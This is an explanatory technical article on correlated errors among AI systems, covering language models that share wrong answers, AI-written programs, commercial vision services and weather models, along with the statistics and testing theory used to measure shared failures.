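Two companies may train models on the same web pages, start from the same published model or use similar training methods. The largest study of how this overlap affects language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

The study uses two sets of multiple-choice results. One, from the AI company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, from Stanford's HELM project, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 12.7% of the time. On HELM, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random picks.

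The researchers then used regression to estimate how agreement varied with the models' characteristics. In the table, "more accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model.

| Change in agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| **Same company** | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| **Same base architecture** | +7.6 points | not tested |
| **Both models more accurate** | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

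The figures in the last row add the separate effects of each model's accuracy to the effect of their combination. On HELM, two accurate models from different companies therefore tend to share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, agreement depends partly on how similar the models' accuracy is. By the same calculation, two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average agree almost as often as an average pair, while a strong model and a weak one agree about two points less.

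Company names are a poor guide to what models share. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. This suggests a common origin, and treating the pair as unrelated would underestimate the effect of sharing a company.

### Whether wrong keys explain why accurate models agree more

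When an answer key is wrong, accurate models tend to give the true answer, and the study counts them as agreeing on a wrong answer. To see how large this effect could be, suppose each question has four options, and two equally accurate models make independent mistakes and choose at random among the wrong options. The table shows how often they would seem to give the same wrong answer.

| Real accuracy of both models | No wrong keys | 1% wrong keys | 3% wrong keys |
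|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| **80%** | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| **90%** | 33% | 59% | 73% |

A few wrong keys could therefore make accurate models appear to share more mistakes, even if they share none beyond chance. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy on HELM, but probably not why average agreement is so high. The Google and Writer models missed the same questions about 22% of the time. For wrong keys alone to produce 60% agreement in such a pair, nearly 9% of all keys would have to be wrong. Wrong keys also do not explain why models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more, since the regression compares models of equal accuracy on the same questions.

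The study's third dataset has a similar problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to measure its error. If the human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model appears too generous on it. Even two perfect models would have identical "errors". Models that agreed more with the human ratings had more correlated errors, but at least part of this pattern would appear even if their real errors were independent.

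Accurate models may also agree because some wrong answers are nearly right. A weak model might guess among all the options, while a stronger one eliminates the absurd ones and is left with the most plausible mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. Someone could find out how much of the accuracy result comes from wrong answer keys by checking the keys for the questions on which accurate models agree, correcting them and repeating the regression.

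### Later studies of shared errors

Later studies confirm that language models from different companies share errors, but the studies differ on how much more models' errors overlap when they have the same developer. The table gives the average φ correlation between models' errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested two ways of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity, and Chen tested an easier mix of questions and a harder set.

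| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| **Gorbett and colleagues, first method** | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| **Gorbett and colleagues, second method** | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Chen, mixed questions** | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| **Chen, harder questions** | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| **Kohli** | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In every row, at least 70% of the correlation remains when the models come from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and the top pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models estimated quantities, Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. They list similar training text and properties of the questions among the possible reasons for the shared errors.

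A lower correlation also doesn't necessarily mean fewer joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept a false claim. With one method, choosing models from different families reduced this rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mainly because some models were much more accurate than others.

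Family may matter so little because it is a crude measure of what models share. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the text that 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' responses shared, controlling for length and character frequency. They then tested whether the same models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

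Pairs of models whose writing was less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of what they wrote. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. The researchers also used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair's wrong answers would coincide by chance, so an attractive wrong option or an error in the answer key that affects all models alike is unlikely to explain the whole result. But similar writing could come from shared training data, similar later training or the models' instructions, and the study cannot separate these causes.

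The way a test is run can also produce shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as would be expected if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model. When a single model took the test repeatedly, such groups appeared only if all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every position, little pattern remained, and part of what remained came from pairs of nearly identical models.

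### A model with two levels of difficulty

Toups and colleagues tried to explain the shared failures of commercial AI services by assuming that some inputs are harder for every service. In their model, a fraction α of inputs is hard. A service with an average failure rate f fails on hard inputs at rate (1 + Δ)f and on easy ones at rate (1 − αΔ/(1 − α))f. Within each group, the services fail independently. The researchers tried different values of α and Δ on each of the eleven datasets and kept those that best matched how often zero, one, two and three services failed.

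In a typical fit, about a quarter of inputs were about 3.5 times as hard as average (α = 0.25, Δ = 2.5). The easy inputs must then be one-sixth as hard as average to keep the overall failure rate the same.

This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with only two levels of difficulty, except that each service keeps its own average failure rate. The lift for two services is the average of the squared relative difficulties:

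0.25 × 3.5² + 0.75 × (1/6)² = 3.1.

For three services, cubing the difficulties instead of squaring them gives a lift of 10.7. The answer-key example also has two levels of difficulty, 0.98 on 1% of questions and 0.02 on the rest, even though every question was equally hard for the models in it.

The fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model could match almost any result. Each dataset has four proportions, for zero, one, two and three failures. These must add up to 100%, and the average number of failures they imply must match the services' error rates, which the model takes as given. These two constraints leave two numbers to explain, and the model has two adjustable values, α and Δ.

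The model also fits worst where joint failures are rare. Toups and colleagues tried values of Δ only up to 5, so no input can be more than six times as hard as average, and the lift for three services cannot exceed 36. On the speech dataset FLUENT, however, the lift was about 260. The model can account for joint failures on at most 0.14% of the recordings, but the measured rate was about 1%. This difference of less than one percentage point hardly affects how well the model matches the four proportions, so the overall fit can look good even when the model greatly underestimates joint failures.

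### Why a good fit cannot identify the cause

Even a perfect fit would not show that some inputs are inherently harder. A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti concerns events that are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern depends only on how many of the events happen and not on which ones. Versions drawn at random from the same population fail in this way. If the sequence of versions could continue indefinitely, the theorem guarantees that their failures can be described as independent once we know some hidden quantity θ. The probability that k particular versions out of N fail and the others succeed is then

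∫ θ^k · (1 − θ)^(N−k) dF(θ),

where F describes how θ varies from one input to another. This is the general form of Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

So for any such versions, some distribution of "difficulty" always reproduces their failures exactly, whatever caused them. The theorem cannot be used to tell whether θ reflects blurred photographs, missing training data or wrong answer keys. It also does not apply in some cases, such as two versions that each fail sometimes but never together. All eleven datasets had a lift above 1, so this exception does not help to explain them.

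Different causes can produce the same failure matrix. Suppose three services each fail on half of a certain 20% of photographs and never fail on the rest. Those photographs might be blurred, so that each service identifies them correctly half the time by luck. Or they might show a skin condition that is rare in a dataset all three companies bought, and that each company's training method has an even chance of learning. Sharper photographs would prevent the failures only in the first case.

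### How to separate the causes

To distinguish the causes, researchers need information from outside the failure matrix. For example, they can measure the difficulty of inputs without using the systems under test, such as from the blur in a photograph or the number of similar examples in the training data. If inputs with the same measured difficulty still produce more joint failures than expected, the systems may share a weakness, or the measure may have missed something that makes inputs hard. When Kohli used disagreement among human annotators as the measure, it explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Human disagreement is therefore a poor guide to what causes models to fail together, but this result does not show what the models share.

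Comparing models from the same company with models from different companies helps only if researchers know how the models were built. Toups and colleagues knew too little about the commercial services they audited to test whether shared components caused the failures.

Stronger evidence comes from changing one possible cause and leaving the others alone. Chen did this by changing only the format of 79 graduate-level science questions. When the questions had multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, which made guessing much less useful, all the models failed the same 10 questions (12.7%). If 20 models guess at random among four options, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will be right, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer. However, a panel of language models graded the written answers, so some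 of the 10 failures could be grading errors.

To test whether shared training data causes joint failures, researchers could train one group of models on the same sample and another group on separate samples of the same size, keeping everything else the same. If shared data is a cause, joint failures should be less common in the second group. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on small models and found that sharing training data made outcomes more alike.

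Separate samples from the same source would still miss many of the same very rare cases, so researchers should train a third group of models on data with rare cases deliberately added. If joint failures on those cases persisted in the second group but fell in the third, the cause would be a shortage of examples, and separately collecting more of the usual data would do little to fix it.

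## Whether shared failure is stronger on hard inputs

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, most joint failures occurred on the harder inputs. This could happen even if the versions failed independently on every one of those inputs, so it does not show that failures are more dependent on each other when inputs are hard. If they were, learning that one version had failed would reveal more about whether another would fail on a hard input than on an easy one.

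### An example with easy and hard inputs

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and each version fails on them with probability 0.001. The other 1% are hard, and each version fails on them with probability 0.3. Within each class, the versions fail independently. The joint failure rate of two versions is then

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.00000099 + 0.0009 = 0.00090099.

Hard inputs account for 99.9% of the joint failures, although the φ correlation among hard inputs is zero.

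If each version fails on a hard input whenever the other does, the joint failure rate rises to about 0.003, and hard inputs again account for more than 99.9% of it. The share of joint failures that occur on hard inputs therefore cannot show whether failures there are dependent.

Adding a third version prevents 70% of the remaining joint failures if failures on hard inputs are independent, but almost none if they are completely dependent.

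### When a system meets harder inputs than its developers tested

The same two versions can look more or less dependent if the proportion of hard inputs changes. In the table below, the failure probabilities stay at 0.001 and 0.3, and the versions still fail independently within each class.

| Share of inputs that are hard | One version fails | Both fail | Lift | φ | Second fails when the first does |
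|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 57 | 0.22 | 23% |
| **10%** | 0.031 | 0.009 | 9.4 | 0.27 | 29% |
| **50%** | 0.151 | 0.045 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 30% |
| **100%** | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 30% |

As the inputs get harder, the joint failure rate rises a hundredfold while the lift falls from 57 to 1. The correlation rises and then disappears. An engineer who monitored only the lift would conclude that the versions were becoming more independent, even though both versions failed together more often.

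This could happen to a speech recogniser that its developers tested mostly on clear recordings but that people use in noisy cars. Suppose 1% of the test recordings are hard, compared with 10% in use. The joint failure rate in testing is 0.0009, a tenth of the true rate in use, 0.009. If the developers instead measure how often one version fails in use (0.031) and apply the lift from testing (57), they get 57 × 0.031², or about 0.054, which is six times too high. Multiplying 0.031 by the 23% chance, measured in testing, that the second version fails when the first does gives 0.007, which is much closer.

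The most reliable method is to measure joint failures separately on easy and hard inputs, then weight each result by how often that class occurs in use. This gives exactly 0.009 in the example. It works only if the developers can recognise hard inputs and know roughly how common they will be.

### Measuring difficulty without using the same models

Researchers should choose their measure of difficulty before looking at the models' failures, because some distribution of difficulty can reproduce almost any pattern of joint failures.

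*KCSAT-ML* (2026) rates the difficulty of 339 mathematics questions from the Korean college entrance exam by the share of students nationwide who got each one wrong. This share helped predict the models' accuracy even after the analysis controlled for question length, point value and other features. Student error rates therefore capture some of what makes a question hard for a model, without using any model's answers.

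### Photographs that people find ambiguous

Toups and colleagues used disagreement between people to measure difficulty in FER+, one of the sets of face photographs in their audit of commercial services. Ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph, and the most common label counted as correct. The researchers grouped the photographs by the share of people who disagreed with that label, from none to half.

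In every group, all three services failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. This was true even for photographs that all ten people had labelled the same way, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. As disagreement among the people increased, so did the services' error rates and the rate at which all three failed together. The difference between the actual joint failure rate and the rate expected under independence also grew, but the ratio of the actual rate to the expected one fell.

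Both trends can appear when the correlation does not change at all. If two versions each fail at rate p and have correlation φ, they fail together at rate p² + φp(1 − p). The excess over independence is

φp(1 − p) as a difference, and 1 + φ(1 − p)/p as a ratio.

As p rises towards one half, the difference grows and the ratio shrinks. For example, suppose φ is 0.4 throughout. If each version fails on 5% of clear photographs, the difference is 1.9 percentage points and the ratio is 8.6. If each fails on 40% of ambiguous photographs, the difference is 9.6 points and the ratio is 1.6. The FER+ result therefore shows that people whose expressions are ambiguous are more likely to be left without a working service, but it doesn't show that the services' errors depend more on each other for those photographs.

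### Skin lesions that dermatologists misjudge

Toups and colleagues found a clearer difference when they divided the 656 photographs of skin lesions by whether two dermatologists had classified them correctly. On the 356 that both dermatologists got right, the two AI models failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. On the 155 that both got wrong, the models' failures were more dependent than over the whole set.

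This is the most direct evidence that systems' failures are more correlated on inputs that people find hard, but the groups are small. By the usual approximation, a sample of 356 gives φ a margin of error of about 0.1, so a weak correlation could have gone unnoticed. The groups might also have been different if two other dermatologists had judged the photographs.

On the 155 photographs both dermatologists had misjudged, the two models failed together and succeeded together more often than expected. The extra joint successes puzzled the researchers, but they follow from the extra joint failures, because the two excesses are always equal when each model's error rate is fixed.

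A shared tendency to answer "benign" could explain both. Suppose half of the 155 lesions were malignant, and each model called 80% of lesions benign regardless of appearance. Each would fail on 80% of the malignant lesions and 20% of the benign ones, or half of the total. Even if their errors were independent within each type, both models would fail on 34% of photographs and both would succeed on 34%. If their errors were independent across all the lesions, each figure would be 25%. The lesions that both dermatologists got right may have been mostly benign, in which case differences between malignant and benign lesions would add little to the models' agreement there. Dividing each group by biopsy result would test this explanation.

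### Ordinary tests and edge cases for AI-written programs

Nogueira and colleagues published the largest comparison of ordinary and unusual inputs in July 2026. They started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and kept 224 after removing those that were too hard, too easy or too short, along with six that allowed several correct outputs. Twelve language models wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. One prompt gave a plain instruction, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 programs per problem across all the models.

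Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input or a network with every point connected to every other. The correct outputs came from human-written solutions. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one of the others.

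For each pair of faulty programs, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed and compared this count with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests, the other fails F₂, and their failures are independent, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. The similarity score is the difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by its standard deviation under independence. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and the share of pairs with significantly dependent failures rose from 65.9% to 71.8%. They conclude that failures become more aligned under more challenging conditions.

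Much of the increase, however, comes from the number of tests. If O is the number of shared failures, the score is

Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))].

The φ correlation between the two failure records is

φ = (O − F₁F₂/T) · T / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂)].

Dividing the first formula by the second leaves √(T − 1), so Z = φ√(T − 1). For the same correlation, two programs have a higher Z if they are run on more tests. The maximum Z is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20.

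| | Ordinary tests | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests per problem** | 10 | 20.6 on average |
| **Average similarity score** | 2.04 | 3.39 |
| **Highest possible score** | 3.00 | 4.43 |
| **Approximate φ** | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| **Pairs with significantly dependent failures** | 65.9% | 71.8% |

If the correlation φ had stayed at 0.68, the larger number of edge cases would still have raised the score to about 3.0, which accounts for roughly 70% of the increase. The rest comes from a rise in φ from about 0.68 to 0.77. These estimates are rough because the number of edge cases varied between problems and the published scores are averages.

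The number of significant pairs also depends on the number of tests. With the usual one-sided threshold of 1.64, a pair counts as significant on ten tests if its φ is at least 0.55, but on 20.6 tests a φ of 0.37 is enough. The share of significant pairs could therefore have risen even if the correlations had stayed the same.

It is also unclear whether the three basic tests were additional to the ten ordinary tests. Nogueira and colleagues describe them as "set apart" and "held-out", which suggests that they were. If the researchers instead took them from the ten, only seven remained. The highest possible score would then be 2.45, and the average φ on ordinary tests would be 0.83, so the correlation would have fallen on edge cases. The seven-test reading is unlikely, because pairs of programs with one by Claude 3 Haiku and one by DeepSeek-Coder-v2 had an average score of 2.40. With seven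 tests, that would require an average φ of 0.98, meaning that nearly every such pair failed exactly the same tests.

The basic tests may also have been among the ten and stayed in the calculation. Every remaining program had passed them, and adding tests that neither program fails raises φ. If a typical program failed between two and four of the other seven tests, the correlation on those seven would be about 0.55 to 0.64, and the rise on edge cases would be larger than the table shows.

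Even a real rise in φ would not show that failures are more dependent among equally hard tests. The score assumes that all tests in a group are equally hard, but Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may vary within each group. In one problem, many programs repeated a step K times when a single calculation would have been enough, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Those tests were very hard for slow programs, while other edge cases may have been easy. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this variation is enough to produce joint failures.

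Programs can also fail in different patterns for the same reason. In a problem about which values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure. Most of the programs shared the mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A few more tests might have made their failure patterns look much more alike.

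### How much the choice of model mattered

Shared failures depended more on the model than on the language or prompt. On ordinary tests, the least similar pair of models was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an average score of 0.80, or a φ of about 0.27. Programs by the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than programs by different models. This gap was 0.78 on edge cases, but after allowing for the number of tests, the gap in φ grew only from about 0.12 to 0.18. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

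Majority voting helped only a little. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The five-program vote achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when the same model wrote all five. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

These models were well behind the best available in 2026, and the researchers excluded problems that most programs solved. The results therefore apply to models working near the limit of their ability, and newer models might find many of the same edge cases easy.

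### Harder questions for language models

Chen found lower correlations on harder questions. Across 15 models, the average correlation (φ) was 0.46 on a mixture of four benchmarks, where the best model scored 92%, and 0.38 on a harder benchmark, where the best scored 85%. Questions that all 15 models failed made up 3.3% of the mixture and 3.0% of the harder benchmark.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models' errors are more independent on hard questions. The mixture ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics, so its questions probably varied more in difficulty, which raises φ. In the example with two classes of input, φ fell from 0.27 to zero as the share of hard inputs rose from 10% to 100%, even though the versions did not change.

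Chen also compared a general set of competition mathematics problems with a set of only the hardest, using the tetrachoric correlation. This measure assumes that a model answers correctly when a hidden, normally distributed score passes a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the models' hidden scores, so it is less sensitive than φ to how often the models fail. The correlation was 0.78 on the general set and 0.69 on the hardest problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 general problems (5.2%) and 13 of 298 of the hardest (4.4%). These counts are too small to show a difference, and they provide no evidence that the models fail together more often on the hardest problems.

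Other studies show that joint failures are more common on harder tasks, but not whether the models' errors are also more dependent. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on about 2,500 questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six failed on 13.2% of questions about applying the system to a particular case, compared with 4.6% of questions about its theory. But the case questions were also harder. All six models were correct on only 25.3% of them, compared with 58.8% of the theory questions. Higher error rates could explain the difference in joint failures even if the models' errors were equally correlated on both types of question.

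### Unusually large and small quantities

Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 15 language models estimation questions. An estimate can be too high or too low by any factor, so the answers show how badly a model failed, which a record of a version's failures and successes does not show.

Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at around two million. When the true answer rose by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), a model's typical estimate rose by 0.21 to 0.48 orders of magnitude less. With a shortfall of 0.3, for example, a model would underestimate one trillion by a factor of about 50 and overestimate ten by a factor of about 40. Averaging several such models would not help much, because they are all wrong in the same direction.

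The most extreme quantities also made the models' errors look more closely related. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83 over all 529 questions. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 without the 43 questions whose answers were above 10¹⁵ or below 10⁻¹⁵, or with other methods that limit the influence of extreme values. The models therefore share errors on ordinary quantities too. Correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 remained after removing the steady tendency to draw estimates towards the middle.

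### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting seemed to be a strong example of AI models failing together on rare inputs. Zhang and colleagues reported that three models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, all underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They attributed this to the models' limited ability to predict conditions outside their training data.

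Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast can produce the same pattern. Weather is partly unpredictable, and a model trained to minimise its squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Record-breaking days are usually those on which the unpredictable part pushed the weather beyond that average. Suppose that temperatures follow a normal distribution and that half of their variance is predictable. On days that are 6°C above normal, the best possible forecasts will average 3°C above normal, and on days that are 10°C above, they will average 5°C above. The underestimate grows as days become more extreme, although no forecaster could have done better with the same information.

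Selecting inputs by their outcome can therefore make several good systems seem to share a failure. A fairer test scores the probability each system gave to a new record on every day, so that false alarms count as well as misses. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran this test on four AI systems that produce a range of possible forecasts, using weather over land in 2022. They outperformed a leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and margin over the old record. For heat, the AI systems' advantage grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank as records became more extreme.

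*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about heat. When forecasting the probability of record-breaking heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% lower error than the physics-based system. Its error was 23% lower for the hottest tenth of conditions, so its advantage was about the same for records as for less extreme heat.

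Some shared weakness may remain. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that all the AI weather models it tested underestimated extremes more as conditions moved further from normal. It examined only places where the weather had turned out to be extreme, so selection could explain part of this pattern. But one model, AIFS, showed almost none of this bias in heatwaves but a strong bias in cold outbreaks. Selection alone would explain this difference only if cold outbreaks were also harder to predict. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few examples of the processes that cause extreme cold.

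*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that four image generators reproduced common visual concepts at about the right frequency but did worse on rare ones. All four may therefore be more likely to fail on unusual requests, though the finding doesn't establish that they fail on the same ones.

### Dependence between the largest errors

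Statisticians who study floods and financial crashes have a measure of whether extremes occur together, called the tail-dependence coefficient. Applied to two AI systems, it begins with the probability that the second system's error is among its worst 1% when the first system's error is among its worst 1%. The same calculation for the worst 0.1%, the worst 0.01% and so on gives a sequence of probabilities, and the coefficient is the value they approach. In symbols, if X and Y are the sizes of the two systems' errors and x_q and y_q are the values that each exceeds with probability 1 − q, the coefficient is

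λ = lim P(Y > y_q | X > x_q) as q approaches 1.

If λ is 0.4, the second system has about a 40% chance of making one of its very worst errors when the first does, however extreme those errors are. If λ is zero, this chance keeps falling as the errors become more extreme.

Errors can be correlated without being dependent in this sense. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* notes that λ is zero for the Gaussian copula, the form of dependence in the bivariate normal distribution. The table shows how slowly the probabilities approach zero when the correlation is 0.5.

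| Errors considered | Chance that the second is this bad when the first is | If independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst 5%** | 24% | 5% | 4.8 |
| **Worst 1%** | 13% | 1% | 13 |
| **Worst 0.1%** | 5.4% | 0.1% | 54 |

The second system protects better against the most extreme errors, even though the lift (the ratio to independence) rises from 4.8 to 54. Here too, judging by the lift alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

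An ordinary correlation calculated from only the worst cases would also be misleading. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* warns that such a correlation changes with the selection even when the underlying relationship does not. If two systems' errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.2 among cases where the first system's error is in its worst 5%. This drop comes entirely from restricting the range of the first system's errors, but a researcher might take it as evidence that the systems become more independent when they fail badly.

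Chen came closest to measuring tail dependence between language models, but knew only whether each answer was right or wrong, and so had to assume hidden scores behind the answers. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the general mathematics problems. A Clayton copula with a tail-dependence coefficient of 0.69 predicted 2.6%. The actual figure was 5.2%. Chen attributes the gap to a group of problems that every model gets wrong, but there were only 17 such problems, so a few grading errors could account for much of the gap.

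Estimating λ directly requires the size of each system's error on the same inputs, including many on which both did very badly. λ is a limit that no finite dataset can reach. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) therefore distinguishes λ from the probability at a chosen threshold, such as the worst 1%, which can be estimated from data.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's 2.51 million answers are the right kind of data, but they cover only 529 questions. The worst 1% is about five questions, and collecting more answers to the same questions would not increase that number. Weather archives are more promising, because the size of each model's error can be calculated at thousands of places twice a day. However, neighbouring places and successive days often have the same weather, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of extreme errors that amount to little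 more than one independent case.

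## How testing leaves rare shared failures behind

Developers usually test a program and correct the mistakes they find before anyone relies on it. This makes the program more reliable, but the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that seldom cause a failure. Suppose a mistake causes failures on a fraction q of inputs, and the developers run n tests on inputs drawn at random from those that occur in use. The chance that none of the tests reveals the mistake is

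(1 − q)^n.

| How often the mistake causes a failure | Chance it survives 200 tests | Chance it survives 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10 inputs** | under one in a billion | practically zero |
| **1 in 100** | 13% | under one in 100 million |
| **1 in 1,000** | 82% | 14% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 98% | 82% |

Each program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to pass 200 random tests. When coding agents repeated the task in 2026, their mistake about circles seems to have caused about 420 failures per million inputs. A program with that mistake would pass 200 tests of the same kind 92% of the time. If several teams make such a mistake, testing is likely to miss it and leave their programs with the same rare failure.

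Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why more testing brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and correcting them helps less. When the 40th failure occurred in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

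Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, ran programs repeatedly on new random inputs. Some mistakes caused failures far more often than others, and the logarithm of a program's failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of mistakes corrected. In figures that Butler and Finelli (1991) reproduce in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, one program failed on 98% of inputs at first, 11% after one correction and 0.08% after five. The line fitted to this program's failure rates implies that each correction cuts the rate to about a quarter, so finding the next mistake takes about four times as many tests.

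### The same tests or separate ones

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes versions that do not change. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended it to versions that developers test and correct. They assume that every failure in testing is noticed and that every correction works. Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a random version still fails on input x after testing with a set of tests t, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the sets that the testers might have used. If two versions have separate, independently chosen tests, then

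P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)².

If they have the same tests, then

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where the variance measures how much the outcome for x depends on which set T the testers happened to choose. With separate tests, the versions remain independent on any given input. With the same tests they generally do not, because a failure that survives in the first version is evidence that the tests missed a mistake, and the second version had no other tests that might have caught it.

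The size of the effect depends on how rarely the mistakes cause failures. Suppose there are three possible mistakes, and each team has a 30% chance of making each one. The first causes failures on 1 in 100 inputs, the second on 1 in 1,000 and the third on 1 in 10,000, and no input is affected by more than one mistake.

| | No testing | 200 tests each, separate | 200 tests, the same for both | All 400 tests on both |
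|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures of one version, per million inputs** | 3,330 | 677 | 677 | 284 |
| **Joint failures, per million inputs** | 999 | 85 | 203 | 85 |
| **Chance the second fails when the first does** | 30% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| **Lift** | 90 | 186 | 443 | 1,057 |

Separate tests reduce joint failures about twelvefold, and identical tests reduce them about fivefold. The difference comes mostly from the most common mistake, for which identical tests leave 7.5 times as many joint failures as separate tests. For the mistake that affects 1 in 1,000 inputs, identical tests leave 1.2 times as many. For the rarest mistake there is almost no difference, because both sets of tests will probably miss it.

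The lift rises in every tested column, although testing always makes joint failures less common, because the rate expected under independence falls even faster.

Popov and Littlewood recommend separate test sets if running tests is the main expense. If writing tests is expensive and running them is cheap, developers with two sets can run both on both versions. In the last column of the table, this more than halves each version's failures but leaves the joint failure rate at 85 per million. The joint rate stays the same because one set is enough to end a joint failure, whether it removes the mistake from one version or from both. When the versions' mistakes affect overlapping but different inputs, running all the tests on both versions can also reduce joint failures, as Popov and Littlewood expect.

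In back-to-back testing, testers who don't know the correct outputs run two versions on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. This cannot reveal a failure in which both versions give the same wrong output. Popov and Littlewood show that in the worst case, where all coincident failures are of this kind, back-to-back testing makes each version more reliable but does not improve a system that fails only when both versions fail. With enough testing, the two versions fail on exactly the same inputs, so using both is no more reliable than using one.

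Other contact between teams can have similar effects. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and the coordinator sends every team the same clarification, the clarification works like a common test that covers a small part of the inputs. An incorrect clarification can give every version the same new mistake.

### Three years of improvements to commercial AI services

Companies also correct machine-learning systems over time. Toups and colleagues examined whether updates between 2020 and 2022 helped with the inputs that every commercial service got wrong. They looked at each case where a service's accuracy on a dataset rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. They counted the inputs the service had previously got wrong as potential improvements, and the ones among these that it now got right as actual improvements.

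On average, the other two services had both failed on 27% of the potential improvements but only 10% of the actual ones. These averages imply that an error was roughly three times as likely to disappear if at least one competitor had got the input right. The share that both had failed on was lower among actual improvements in every case studied, and the pattern held with other thresholds for what counted as an improvement. When a service got worse, its new errors fell disproportionately on inputs the other two already got wrong.

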